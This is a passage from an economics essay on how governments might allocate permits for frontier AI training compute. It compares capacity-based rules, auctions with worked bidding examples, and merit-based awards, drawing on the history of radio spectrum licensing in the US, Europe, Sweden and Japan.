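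### Few developers, scarce chips and other uses

When there are only a few developers, they can watch one another, and they meet again every year. Each may hold back for fear that buying more chips would prompt the others to buy more too. The formula, which assumes a single decision, would then predict too much building. An open agreement to limit purchases could break competition law, but developers might hold back without one. Having few bidders could also keep the auction price well below $60,000. The government would then lose revenue, but capacity would still equal the cap.

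The model assumes that developers can buy as many chips as they like at a constant price, which was far from true in 2026. If suppliers could deliver only 1.5 million chips, the four developers would bid the price up from $30,000 to $45,000 and still spend $67.5 billion in total. Fewer chips would sit idle, at 500,000, and suppliers would receive $22.5 billion more than at the original price. Hospitals or universities that wanted chips for work outside the cap would also face the higher price.

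Each developer's own cost per unit of capacity may also rise as it builds more, for instance because it runs out of good sites with enough electricity. Developers then no longer spend a constant fraction of what the permits are worth. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) works through a case in which cost rises with the square of effort and finds that the fraction spent increases with the size of the prize. Raising the value of permits would therefore increase waste faster than the simple formula implies.

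The assumption that a chip without a permit does nothing is perhaps the least realistic. Under a cap on training alone, developers can use their other chips for inference or rent them out. Let s be what a surplus chip earns over its life. Each surplus chip now loses only c − s, and a permit adds only v − s, so the formula becomes

K = A × (v − s)(n − 1)/(n × (c − s))

If s is $20,000, the four developers build 5.25 million chips, more than twice as many as before. The waste is $42.5 billion, only a little more than when the surplus chips did nothing, because each of the 4.25 million surplus chips loses $10,000 instead of $30,000. An inspector would find no idle chips, because the surplus ones would all be doing work worth less than the chips cost. Once s reaches c, chips pay for themselves without permits, and how many chips developers build depends on demand for the other work.

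Predictions can also be wrong because people don't behave as the theory assumes. In laboratory contests of this type, they usually spend more than predicted, sometimes more in total than the prize is worth. Most subjects compete for small sums, though, and a company planning a data centre would presumably take more care. *Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta) compared contest types in a laboratory and found the most effort where the best performer took everything, as theory predicts. In theory, people put in the same effort whether a prize is shared in proportion to performance or given to one winner drawn with odds in that proportion. So an official with a few indivisible training runs to give out wouldn't reduce overbuilding by holding a lottery with one ticket per chip.

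### Charging winners for what others lose

Governments can't always sell permits before developers build capacity. Developers may already own many chips when a cap takes effect, and they build for next year's permits while using this year's. It therefore matters whether a sale held after developers build can still give them the right incentives to build.

Rogerson's *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem* (1992) studies a general version of this situation, in which people invest first and make a joint decision later. One of its results concerns Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms. Under a VCG mechanism, officials ask each developer what permits are worth to it and choose the allocation with the highest total value. Each winner then pays the loss it imposes on the others, which is the value they could have had if it had not taken part minus the value they actually get. No developer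 can gain by misreporting. According to *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2023), Rogerson found that under a VCG mechanism, any single bidder's investment is profitable if and only if it raises total welfare.

In the example, suppose the four developers own exactly 1 million chips and one of them buys another. To use it, the developer has to take a permit that a rival would have used to earn $90,000. It pays $90,000 for the permit and earns $90,000 with the chip, so it loses the $30,000 it spent on the chip. Had the four owned fewer than a million chips, the new one would have displaced nobody, so the developer would have paid nothing for the permit and kept the $60,000 that the chip added, net of its price. In both cases the developer's profit or loss equals society's. Under the capacity rule, the developer that bought one chip too many gained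 $67,500 at its rivals' expense and paid them nothing.

Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015), in *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, show that a rule which allocates goods efficiently also leads to efficient investment only if nobody can gain by misreporting. If people can gain, the size of that problem is tied to how inefficient investment becomes. The analysis is quite different without payments. For that case, Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, find that a simple pass-fail standard can work best when applicants invest in the quality being judged.

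Welfare in these results means the value that developers get from the permits, plus what the government collects. If a training run endangers people who aren't bidding, the developer's VCG payment doesn't include a charge for that danger unless officials add one.

Rogerson's result also takes the other developers' choices as given. Suppose one developer builds a million chips before the rest have started. A rival that then added a chip would have to pay $90,000 to use it, so the rivals build nothing. With no rivals to displace, the first developer pays nothing for its million permits and ends up with all the capacity, even though the total amount is exactly right.

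Developers can also invest too little in total. In an example from Akbarpour and colleagues, adapted here to permits, the cap has room for either one large training run or two small ones. An established developer's large run is worth $10 billion. Two smaller developers could each invest $1 billion to make a small run worth $9 billion. If both invest, they win the permits, and the total gain is $16 billion after costs. But if neither expects the other to invest, neither will, because a single small run loses to the large one. The established developer then wins, and the gain is only $10 billion. Both outcomes are stable because neither small developer can do better by changing only its own decision.

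### Rules that are only nearly efficient

A VCG mechanism requires officials to find the exact best allocation. That is easy with identical chips, but it can be very hard when developers apply for training runs of different sizes and officials have to choose the best combination that fits under the cap. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and in large cases they use fast methods that come close to the best answer. Akbarpour and colleagues found that nearly efficient allocation does not, in general, give developers nearly efficient incentives to invest.

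They show this with a deliberately extreme rule. If one application accounts for at least 99 per cent of the total value of all applications, officials approve that one alone. Otherwise they approve the combination with the highest total value that fits under the cap. This rule always achieves at least 99 per cent of the possible value. Suppose developer A's run needs 40 per cent of the cap and is worth almost nothing, developer B's needs 60 per cent and is worth $10 million, and a third developer's needs 50 per cent and is worth $5 million. Officials approve A and B together, and A pays nothing because it displaces nobody.

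Next, A gets the chance to spend $2 billion to raise the value of its run by very slightly more than $2 billion. It does so because its permit is still free and it makes a small gain. But A's application now accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total value, so officials approve it alone and reject B, although B's run would still fit. After subtracting the $2 billion, almost nothing is left, whereas approving both would have preserved B's $10 million. The rule can therefore lose nearly all of the net gain once investment is counted, even though it secures 99 per cent of the available value when investment is ignored.

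To fix this, the official has to change how winners are chosen, because changing the prices alone wouldn't help. Akbarpour and colleagues prove that payment schemes that choose winners the same way and make honest reporting the best strategy all give developers the same incentive to invest. The problem arises when a developer that would have won anyway raises the value of its run, and the official's method then leaves others worse off without making that developer pay for their loss. If a method never does this, its guarantee for allocation also holds when one developer can invest.

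Some simple methods pass. One is to rank applications by value per unit of compute and approve them in order until the next one doesn't fit, then approve the single most valuable application instead if it is worth more than all of those together. This always achieves at least half the possible value, with or without investment. Akbarpour and colleagues also adapt a more complicated method that gets as close to 100 per cent as officials like, given more computing time. *From Best Responses to Learning* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) extends the analysis to investors who can't work out their best choice in advance and learn from experience. The guarantee stays the same when the outcome is measured against the best fixed choice in hindsight.

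These are worst-case results, so they don't predict how much an ordinary approximate rule would lose. With a dozen applicants, a computer could probably find the best combination exactly and avoid the problem. The problem matters more if officials ration many small amounts of compute among hundreds of applicants.

### Overbuilding that a race would cause anyway

Developers may also build too much for reasons unrelated to the allocation rule. The company that leads the market may win most of the customers, so any company trying to get ahead has a reason to hold spare chips. The textbook *An Introduction to Contests* groups patent races with contests for a shared prize, because in both the participants spend money to improve their own odds at others' expense. The model can therefore cover overbuilding caused by the allocation rule and by competition for customers.

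The example can be extended to include an $80 billion prize for market leadership, with each developer's chance of winning equal to its share of all installed chips, whether or not those chips have permits. If officials auction permits to use chips, competition for the prize alone leads the four developers to build 2 million chips, a million more than they are allowed to run. The auction doesn't discourage this, because even a chip without a permit improves its owner's odds. The permit price rises from $60,000 to about $90,000 because developers already have spare chips.

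If officials instead allocate permits by capacity, each chip improves both a developer's odds in the race and its share of permits, and developers build 4.25 million chips in total. Switching from this rule to the auction would therefore remove 2.25 million of the 3.25 million surplus chips. The race causes the remaining million. If the leadership prize were $40 billion or less, the auction would leave no surplus, because developers would need the first million chips for their permits anyway.

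The actual size of the race effect depends on what determines who wins the race, which the model assumes is installed chips. If leadership depended only on the compute that developers may legally use, they would compete by bidding more for permits, and the cap would hold the total down. Some of the surplus chips built for the race might also be useful, for example if they brought better products to customers sooner.

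An official could limit building caused by the race directly by requiring permits to install chips, not just to use them. Developers would then bid more for the million permits because they value leading, but the number of chips would not increase. However, such a cap would restrict inference as well as training.

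## Selling permits by auction

In the model, the auction worked well because developers bid against one another until a permit cost nearly the $60,000 it was worth. Governments selling similar rights don't always get such bidding. In 2000, the British government raised about 650 euros per inhabitant from mobile-phone licences, while the Swiss government raised 20 euros per inhabitant from licences of similar value. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer 2001) attributes much of the variation between countries that year to the auction rules officials chose.

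### Choosing the rules

Suppose a government caps training at 10^27 FLOP a year and wants to sell permits for all of it. It could offer ten lots of 10^26 FLOP, each enough to keep about 8,000 of the chips in the earlier example busy all year. But a small developer that needs a tenth of a lot would have to buy ten times what it needs. If the government instead offered a thousand lots of 10^24 FLOP, that developer could buy the right amount, but a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to win 500 lots. If it won only 300, it would have paid for permits that don't cover the run.

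Package bids remove that risk, because a developer can offer one sum for all 500 lots and win either all of them or none. But officials then have to find the best combination of packages, which is a version of the knapsack problem. Private firms are working on something similar for ordinary compute. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a planned exchange where a buyer could ask for an uninterrupted stretch of computing, or accept more hours on older chips if they cost less.

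Officials also choose how long a permit lasts and how early to sell it. One-year permits let them tighten the cap soon after they find it too loose. But developers order chips and build data centres well before they use them, which is risky if they don't know whether they will win permits. If officials sell some permits two or three years before they become valid, developers can learn how much they may run before deciding how much to build.

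The bidding can be sealed or open. In a sealed uniform-price auction, each developer privately lists what it would pay for each lot, officials accept the highest bids until the lots run out, and all winners pay the same price per lot. In an ascending auction, the price rises in rounds until developers want no more lots than are available. Klemperer, an economist who advised the British government on its sale, thinks ascending auctions are more likely to give licences to the bidders who value them most. However, bidders can use early rounds to signal how they might share the lots, and later rounds to punish a rival who doesn't cooperate. Weaker bidders may not enter, since a stronger one can always outbid them.

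Sealed bids make it harder for bidders to signal to each other and give weaker bidders more hope of winning. Klemperer is referring to auctions in which winners pay what they bid, so a strong bidder may bid too low and lose to a weaker one. The British team at first planned a hybrid auction for four licences, in which open bidding would continue until five bidders remained and those five would then submit sealed bids.

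The reserve price is the lowest bid that officials will accept. It matters most when there are few bidders, but there is little public information to base it on. Salmon describes buyers of compute phoning a cloud company for a quote. More price information may become public, since Gupta, in *AI compute has a governance problem*, counts three regulated exchanges that have announced compute derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of compute. Those contracts would show the price of chip time, but not the value of a training permit. Officials could estimate the permit's value once a cap was in force. If an hour on a chip rented for $5 with a permit and $3 without one, the permit would be worth about $2 an hour.

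One other rule limits how many lots a bidder may win, and another sets when the winners pay. The spectrum sales show that both can fail badly.

### A sale to four bidders

Suppose four developers bid for the ten lots of 10^26 FLOP in a sealed uniform-price auction. Each bids what a lot is worth to it, minus the cost of chips and electricity. Each developer's bids, in millions of dollars, fall with each extra lot because developers do their most valuable training first.

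| Developer | First lot | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Lots won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| B | 95 | 75 | 65 | 45 | – | 3 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 50 | – | – | 2 |
| D | 55 | 30 | – | – | – | 1 |

The ten highest bids win, the lowest of them D's bid of 55. Every winner pays the highest losing bid, C's 50, so the price is $50 million per lot and the government collects $500 million. The permits are worth $775 million in total to the winners, and no other allocation would have a higher total value.

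A can increase its profit by hiding some of its demand. With honest bids, it makes a profit of $130 million on four lots. If it leaves out its fourth bid, C wins that lot, and the highest losing bid falls to B's $45 million. A then gets three lots at $45 million each and makes a profit of $135 million. The government loses $50 million, and a lot worth $60 million to A goes to C, which values it at $50 million. A reserve price above about $47 million would have removed A's gain from hiding demand, but officials would have had to guess that figure before seeing any bids.

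VCG payments, which charge each winner the value that other bidders lose because that winner took part, would remove A's reason to hide demand but would be awkward to defend in public. A would pay about $31 million a lot, because without A those lots would go to bids as low as $30 million. D, the smallest developer, would pay $50 million for its one lot. The government would collect $380 million instead of $500 million.

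### Idle chips, and cases where building still goes wrong

Suppose D also owns a warehouse full of idle chips. Under a capacity rule they would increase its share, but auction officials look only at bids, so D still wins one lot. D could win a second by bidding $61 million for it, but that would push out A's fourth bid and raise the price to $60 million per lot. D would then pay $120 million for two lots worth $85 million to it, turning its $5 million profit into a $35 million loss.

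Investment in chips can still be inefficient if developers own chips before the sale. In the earlier example, a chip cost $30,000 and did work worth $90,000. A developer that already has the chip, and can't resell it, will pay up to $90,000 for a permit. A newcomer that could do $105,000 of work with each chip will pay only up to $75,000, because it still has to buy the chip. Once the chip exists, it makes sense to use it. But developers who expect this advantage may rush to build before the sale to discourage rivals. Rogerson's result doesn't rule this out. Selling permits earlier leaves developers less time to do this.

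Developers may also buy permits to keep them from rivals. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, model a company that holds M licences when one more comes up for sale. Each licence earns π(1) if the company has the market to itself and π(2) if a rival enters. The rival will bid up to π(2), and the company will bid up to

V = (M + 1) × π(1) − M × π(2)

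because winning also protects its profits on the licences it already holds. Suppose a developer has four permits, each earning $100 million without a rival and $60 million with one. The rival stops bidding at $60 million, while the developer would go up to $260 million. It wins the fifth permit for about $60 million, and would gain from buying it even if it never used it, since keeping the rival out is worth $160 million on the other four. The country could then end up with less capacity than the cap allows. If taking part in the auction costs money, the rival may not bother, and the price falls to the reserve.

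Uncertainty about future caps can have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer already has a chip for every permit and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the government will lift the cap next year. If a spare $30,000 chip would do $90,000 of work once the cap was lifted, its expected value is $36,000, so the developer buys it. At a 30 per cent chance, the expected value would be only $27,000, and the developer wouldn't buy it. Buying early makes sense only if chips are slow to arrive, as they were in 2026. Officials could discourage such stockpiling by promising caps several years ahead, but they would then find it harder to tighten the cap as algorithms improved.

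A developer that can't borrow may win too few permits even if it would make the best use of them. Capacity still matches the cap, but some of it belongs to richer companies that earn less from each permit.

### American radio licences

The United States has assigned radio licences by hearings, lotteries and auctions, a history that Bazelon, Beider and Moore trace in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office. Under a 1927 law, rival applicants argued at comparative hearings over who would serve the public best. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which later took over licensing, needed more than two years of hearings to assign cellular telephone licences in the 30 largest markets, and it ran out of good ways to choose between strong applications. According to the trade publication RCR Wireless, one applicant won Los Angeles because it proposed a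 network of 24 cells instead of 23.

Courts could also reject a criterion after years of use. The FCC had favoured broadcast station owners who would help run their stations. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that this preference was arbitrary, and the FCC froze all its comparative cases.

The US first moved from hearings to lotteries for assigning radio licences in 1981, according to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, thirty years after Leo Herzel had argued for auctions. Lotteries made it worthwhile for almost anyone to apply. Thirty mid-sized cellular markets drew more than 5,000 applications, and the least valuable licences drew about 400,000, according to an interview in Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024). Some winners made tens of millions of dollars. The US Government Accountability Office's *Telecommunications* (2005)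 notes that several years could pass before a licence reached a company able to build a network.

Congress authorised auctions in 1993, partly to reduce the budget deficit. The first, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million. The FCC used a new kind of ascending auction, in which bidding on every licence stayed open until nobody raised a bid on any of them, so that companies could assemble licences for neighbouring areas. That December it began auctioning the A and B blocks of mobile-phone licences, which drew only 30 applicants and raised $7.7 billion. Companies had resold just three of the 99 licences by the time Bazelon and colleagues wrote, which suggests that most had gone to firms that wanted to use them.

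The FCC reported that licences took an average of 720 days to award by hearing, 412 by lottery and 233 by auction. The agency was judging its own programme and had used the three methods for different licences in different years, so these differences don't reliably measure how much time auctions save. GAO also found auctions faster, averaging under a year from application to licence, compared with more than 18 months for hearings.

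The cost to the government is harder to compare because nobody has a reliable figure for the FCC's hearings. The FCC spent $49 million on auctions from 1994 to 1996, perhaps half of it on reusable design and equipment. Applicants' own spending probably matters more. Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, point out that companies improve their chances at hearings by paying lawyers, engineers and lobbyists, whose work is mostly of no use to anyone else. Companies at an auction do so by bidding more, which gives the government money it can spend.

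Estimates of revenue from the FCC's spectrum auctions conflict. Kwerel and Strack, who worked for the FCC, put it at over $32 billion from 32 auctions by February 2001. GAO reports $14.5 billion from 59 auctions by November 2005. The estimates may differ because some totals include bids that winners never paid.

Unpaid bids were a serious problem in the C block, a set of mobile-phone licences that the FCC reserved mainly for small businesses. Winners could pay over ten years at a low interest rate, with only interest due for the first six. They bid $10.2 billion, which even after adjusting for the cheap credit was about $0.80 per person per megahertz (a unit of spectrum), compared with about $0.50 in the A and B blocks. One company defaulted on $874 million almost immediately, and the second-largest winner sought bankruptcy protection while owing more than $1 billion. Critics argued that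 the terms let bidders gamble on rising licence prices, with little to lose if prices fell. The FCC quickly resold the first defaulted licences for about the same amount. A default on a compute permit could be harder to remedy, because the developer might already have used the permit to train a model.

### The European 3G sales

European governments sold licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones in 2000 and 2001. Britain went first. It had four established operators and offered five licences, with a limit of one per company, so at least one newcomer had to win. Nine newcomers entered. The Dutch copied Britain's ascending auction but had five licences for five established operators, and the strongest outsiders joined those operators as partners. One weak outsider stayed in until an operator wrote threatening to sue it for damages if it kept bidding.

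| Sale in 2000 | Licences | Bidders | Revenue | What the government had expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, March–April | 5 | 13 | 39 billion euros | – |
| Netherlands, July | 5 | 6 | Under 3 billion euros | Almost 10 billion |
| Italy, October | 5 | 6 | Under 14 billion euros | More than 25 billion |
| Switzerland, November–December | 4 | 4 | 20 euros per inhabitant | About 1,000 per inhabitant at one time |

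Italian officials tried to avoid the Dutch result with a rule that let them withdraw a licence if too few serious bidders entered. Six companies entered for five licences, and one gave up within two days. In Switzerland, the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the sale, partly because the government allowed last-minute joint bids. The remaining companies paid almost exactly the reserve price, which officials had set very low. They also successfully fought an attempt to change the rules.

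Germany let the bidding decide whether four, five or six companies would win. One bidder suggested in a newspaper interview that a rival could operate on its network if the rival failed to win a licence, which looked like an invitation to stop bidding.

Fading enthusiasm for 3G during the year explains part of the fall in prices. By the week before the Swiss sale, analysts' forecasts had dropped to between 400 and 600 euros per inhabitant, still at least twenty times the result. Klemperer thinks the British hybrid would have done better in the later sales, but he had recommended it in advance and nobody tried it there. In *Auction design and auction outcomes*, Koutroumpis and Cave (2018) studied two decades of mobile spectrum auctions in 85 countries and found that the design affected the prices companies paid.

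In a compute auction, the number of established developers matters as much as the auction format. A government that offered four equal permits, limited to one per developer, to an industry with four leading developers would repeat the Dutch mistake.

### Do high fees reduce later investment?

Developers would probably complain that money spent on permits can't go into data centres. Kwerel and Strack reply that a fee already paid can't affect a sensible decision about what to build next. Suppose a company has paid $3 billion for a licence and can build a network for $10 billion that will earn $12 billion. It should still build, because it will lose $1 billion overall if it does and $3 billion if it doesn't. A company that got the licence for free should also build.

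That argument assumes the company can raise the $10 billion. After a large payment it may have little cash, and lenders may refuse to lend it more. Kwerel and Strack accept that a company that overpaid could go bankrupt and that legal disputes could delay construction, but they expect a new owner to finish any project worth building. But a training permit that lasts a year could expire before a long bankruptcy ends.

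GSMA's *Effective Spectrum Pricing* (2018), a report by the mobile operators' trade association, argues that past fees continue to affect owners' decisions. *Impact of spectrum prices on consumers* makes the long-run argument that companies would never earn a return if they ignored fixed costs when setting prices or investing. In Gruber's model in *Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Market for Mobile Telecommunications* (2002), higher fees leave room for fewer competitors. A fee could then affect investment by changing which companies stay in the market, even if it didn't change what the remaining companies built.

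The empirical studies disagree. GAO concluded from economic research and interviews that American auctions had little or no effect on network building, but eight members of its expert panel said that auctions increase investment, five saw no effect and seven said that auctions reduce it. GSMA Intelligence's *The impact of spectrum prices on consumers* reports evidence that high prices can reduce coverage and slow data speeds, although GSMA Intelligence's parent body represents the companies that pay the fees. Cambini and Garelli's *Spectrum Fees and Market Performance* found no significant link between fees and operators' revenue in 24 countries from 2005 to 2014, but didn't test investment. The sunk-cost argument seems roughly right for companies that can borrow easily, but the evidence is too weak to dismiss the financing problem for those that can't.

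Annual training permits also differ from spectrum licences, which companies typically buy once for many years. A developer deciding whether to build can still avoid next year's permit fee, so the fee should affect its decision. If high fees deter too many developers, bids will fall until all the permits sell, provided that the reserve price isn't too high. The fees therefore don't necessarily cause too little to be built overall.

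### Rich bidders and harm to others

Auctions may favour the richest developers. Kwerel and Strack think that with efficient capital markets, the bidder with the best business plan will get the best financing. They note that small businesses won licences in 22 of 27 non-broadcast spectrum auctions. Some people told GAO that auctions limit the field to large companies, though some pointed out that large companies had also dominated the hearings. Lenders may find a new AI laboratory harder to judge than a phone company, so officials might want to help smaller bidders directly.

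Governments could set lots aside for small developers, give those developers a bidding credit (a discount on what they pay), or limit how many lots any one bidder may win. The four-bidder sale shows what each option could cost, assuming everyone bids honestly and the main sale has no reserve price.

| Rule | Lots to A, B, C and D | Revenue | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 4, 3, 2, 1 | $500 million | None |
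| Two lots set aside for small developers | 3, 3, 2, 2 | $480 million, plus whatever D pays for its two lots | $30 million |
| 25 per cent credit for D | 4, 3, 2, 1 | $487.5 million | None |
| Limit of three lots each | 3, 3, 3, 1 | $300 million | $10 million |

The credit is too small to get D another lot. It would have to exceed 50 per cent, and a credit that large could also help a badly run company beat a good one. In the first American auction, a 25 per cent credit on three of the ten licences didn't help any of the favoured businesses win. In the C block, nearly every bidder qualified for the credit, and competition pushed the bids up.

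The set-aside guarantees D its lots, but without competition D may pay only a token price. Revenue need not fall if several small companies bid. The American set-asides attracted so many small bidders that Bazelon and colleagues found no loss of federal revenue. Cramton and colleagues warn that a set-aside may still bring in companies with higher costs. It can also give large companies a reason to work through small ones. In the American sales, a qualifying small business could get up to 85 per cent of its equity from large investors, and Sony and Qualcomm backed the largest C block winner.

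A share limit is the most direct protection against a developer that buys permits to shut out rivals. In the example, it also lowers the price from $50 million to $30 million, because neither A nor B can bid for a fourth lot. If officials cut the limit to two lots, the four developers could buy only eight of the ten. A limit can also block a training run that needs more lots than one bidder may hold, which is a drawback unless the limit is partly meant to prevent such large runs.

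Bids also leave out harm to people who aren't bidding. Suppose each lot A uses causes an expected $20 million of harm to others, while the other developers' training causes none. A's fourth lot is then worth only $40 million to society, less than C's third. If officials charged A an extra $20 million per lot, A would lower its bids by that amount and lose the fourth lot to C. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the expected harm from a frontier training run, and a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe after it happened. A charge would also let a rich enough bidder go ahead with a run that officials thought should not happen.

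For dangers of that kind, officials could admit only developers that meet safety and security conditions, and cancel the permits of any that stop meeting them. This is compatible with an auction, since a licence can carry the same terms however the government assigns it, as Kwerel and Strack note. The conditions cost money to meet and to inspect, and the expense is hardest on small developers. Screening out bidders can also weaken the bidding. Italy removed two weak candidates in a preliminary review before its 3G auction, and Klemperer thinks that in a sealed-bid sale their presence might have frightened the stronger companies into bidding more.

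## Awarding permits on merit

Officials who check bidders' safety before an auction are already applying a test of merit. They could rely on merit entirely, scoring every application and giving permits to the best ones. A developer with little money could then win, and officials could favour training that benefits people who aren't bidding. But developers will try to raise their scores, and how they do so depends on what the test rewards.

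### What applicants do to score well

| What the test rewards | Example | How a developer scores | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity already built | A data centre ready to start the run | Builds before it has a permit | Developers that lose have idle chips |
| Promises to build | A plan to install 100,000 chips within two years | Promises more than its rivals | Developers break their promises, or keep them and build too much |
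| Past results | Good research, or few accidents with earlier models | Does more such work, or publicises it better | Newcomers have no record to show |
| Lower risk | Strong security and well-tested safeguards | Becomes safer, or looks safer | Money goes into passing the test |

A permit is useless without chips, but requiring developers to own the chips before they apply can leave many chips idle. Suppose the government has four permits, each for 250,000 chips, and accepts applications only from developers that already own that many. As in the earlier example, a chip costs $30,000 and does $90,000 of work with a permit and none without one. A developer therefore spends $7.5 billion to qualify and can do $22.5 billion of work if it wins. If officials draw the winners at random from those who qualify, building is worthwhile as long as the chance of winning is at least one in three. Up to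 twelve developers could therefore build, which would leave 2 million chips idle, as much waste as the proportional capacity rule causes with very many developers.

Officials could avoid this by accepting a plan to build instead of finished data centres, but a developer can profit from a promise it may not keep. Suppose a bigger promise raises a developer's chance of winning a permit worth $300 million from 40 to 70 per cent, a gain of $90 million on average. A winner that breaks its promise pays a $50 million fine, and the developer expects to break it half the time. Because it pays only if it wins and then breaks the promise, the fine costs it about $18 million on average, so it makes the promise. A much larger fine would make developers more careful about what they promise, but those that still promised a lot would build the data centres even if they no longer needed them.

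Past results are harder to change quickly, and a developer can't improve them by buying chips. But judging on past results favours established companies, and counting reported accidents gives developers a reason not to report them. Officials could judge the proposed work instead, as expert reviewers do when allocating time on many publicly owned computers.

### Pass marks when applicants really improve

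Spending to raise a score can be useful. Officials who reward good security, for example, want developers to spend money on it. Augias and Perez-Richet model this case with officials who choose among a very large number of applicants and can't charge them. Each applicant starts with a score for one trait and can pay to raise it. The cost rises with the square of the improvement, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. Officials care about the final scores of the applicants they select, and all applicants place the same value on being selected. Before anyone invests, officials announce a rule, which can be a pass mark or a chance of selection that depends on the score.

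Suppose a permit is worth $100 million, and a developer can raise its security score by 10 points for $25 million or by 20 points for $100 million. With a pass mark of 70, developers that start between 50 and 70 improve to exactly 70. Those below 50 don't try, because reaching 70 would cost more than the permit is worth. Those already above 70 have no reason to improve.

A lottery could address the problem at the top, but it would create problems for developers that start lower. Officials could give developers an even chance of a permit at 70 points and a guaranteed permit at 80. A developer that starts at 75 would then pay about $6 million to reach 80. One that starts at 55 would have to pay $56 million for an even chance of a $100 million permit, so it would give up. One that starts at 60 would pay $25 million to reach 70, as officials wanted, but would still be refused a permit half the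 time.

Augias and Perez-Richet prove that a single pass mark beats any such lottery if high starting scores are no more common than lower ones in the relevant range. The pass mark should be higher than the lowest score officials would find acceptable, because some applicants improve only if officials will reject adequate ones. If improving becomes more expensive, officials should lower the mark, though fewer applicants will get in. A pass mark is still best when there are too few permits for everyone, but it may have to be higher. It is also still best if officials count applicants' spending as a cost, but it should then be lower.

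A frontier permit scheme might have only half a dozen applicants, so officials couldn't predict how many would pass. If six passed and there were four permits, officials would need another way to choose, such as an auction among the six. The leading developers' scores might also cluster near the top, where the proof doesn't apply. And the result doesn't support a pass mark for installed chips unless officials value the chips themselves.

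Tougher screening can also backfire. *A Model of Challenge Funds* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2021) studies funds that make applicants compete for grants to tackle social problems. In the model, applicants may invest less when the fund demands more rigorous proof that an idea works, such as a pilot project. A larger budget can have the same effect.

### Lotteries when applicants only polish their scores

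If spending raises the score without improving anything, some randomness usually helps, as Augias and Perez-Richet note. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study applicants who can exaggerate their merit at a constant cost per point. The officials in their model want to choose the most deserving applicants but also to limit the money applicants waste.

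Suppose a permit is again worth $100 million, and a developer can pay consultants $5 million per point to raise its score by improving its paperwork, without becoming any safer. If the pass mark is 80, developers with true scores between 60 and 80 pay to reach it. They spend $50 million each on average if their true scores are evenly spread.

Officials could instead guarantee a permit at 70 points and, between 50 and 70, have each point add 5 percentage points to a developer's chance of getting one. An extra point would then be worth $5 million to a developer and cost $5 million, so developers would gain nothing by exaggerating. If scores were evenly spread, both rules would award the same number of permits. The lottery would give permits to some developers scoring in the 50s while rejecting better ones in the 60s, but no developer would waste money on consultants.

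Li and Qiu find that when there are enough permits for a sizeable share of applicants, officials should randomise around the cutoff in roughly this way. When there are many applicants for one permit, the best rule is close to giving it to the highest scorer. Even then, officials gain by randomising among a small group near the top, because those applicants are almost equally good and would otherwise spend heavily to outdo one another.

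Most safety scores would reward both spending that makes a developer safer, such as hiring security engineers, and spending that may only make it look safer, such as training its model on familiar test questions. Augias and Perez-Richet leave this mixed case to future research. Until someone solves it, officials choosing between a pass mark and a lottery have to judge which kind of spending their test mostly encourages.

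### Sweden's 3G licences

In 2000, while other European governments were auctioning 3G licences, Sweden awarded four by comparing the plans of ten groups. Swedish law capped fees at the regulator's administrative costs, according to Ericsson's *Historic highs*. The BBC listed the criteria as financial strength, technical feasibility, speed of building and commitment to geographical coverage. Each winner paid about 100,000 kronor (roughly $10,000), while companies in Germany paid an average of 8.5 billion euros per licence, as IT World Canada noted.

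All four winners promised to cover at least 8.86 million people by the end of 2003, which was 99.98 per cent of the population of a large and sparsely populated country. The applicants set this target themselves, and IT World Canada quoted a comment that none of them had needed to promise so much. The regulator, PTS, rejected Telia, the former state monopoly.

The winners soon wanted more time. Vodafone asked for an extension to 2005, partly because it had trouble getting permits for its masts. Orange asked for three more years and wanted to cover only 8.3 million people, about 94 per cent of the population, according to CORDIS's *Information society developments in EU suffer 3G blow*. It also complained that Telia had joined Tele2, another winner, to use Tele2's licence. Orange argued that this effectively added a fifth competitor and voided its own obligations, vLex reports.

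PTS rejected Orange's request for a delay, but Orange decided not to build a 3G network in Sweden. In January 2004, a company owned by Tele2 and Telia's successor, TeliaSonera, agreed to buy Orange's licence, according to RCR Wireless News' *Swedish 3G license holder takes on second license* (2004). The purchase would give TeliaSonera shared control of two of the four licences, although PTS had rejected Telia's application. Operators were still building the Swedish networks in 2007.

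The coverage promises can't have helped PTS much in ranking the winners, since all four promised practically the same thing. The promises could also have caused overbuilding, because if each company had kept its promise separately, they would have built four networks in places with very few customers. But the contest wasn't the only reason for the delays, since telecoms companies all over Europe were cutting spending. One industry analyst told RCR Wireless that every regulator would have to accept delays except Finland's, which had set no coverage requirements or deadlines. By 2008 PTS was auctioning spectrum, and its *Licences in 2500-2690 MHz* (2008) reports that five bidders paid a total of 2.1 billion kronor.

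### Japan's base-station plans

Japan also awarded 5G spectrum by comparing applicants' plans. In April 2019 its communications ministry approved all four applicants. Each had to launch in every prefecture within two years and put base stations in at least half of 4,500 blocks across the country within five, according to 5GWorldPro's *Japan awards 5G spectrum, services planned to launch in 2020* (2019). Beyond this minimum, the ministry favoured plans with higher deployment rates and more base stations (New Breeze, 2019). It also considered how operators would serve companies that sell phone service over other companies' networks.

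5G Observatory lists the four operators' coverage promises and the spectrum they won. Each got the same amount in the 28 GHz band, but their shares of the lower bands differed.

| Operator | Promised coverage after five years | Spectrum in the 3.7 and 4.5 GHz bands |
|---|---|---|
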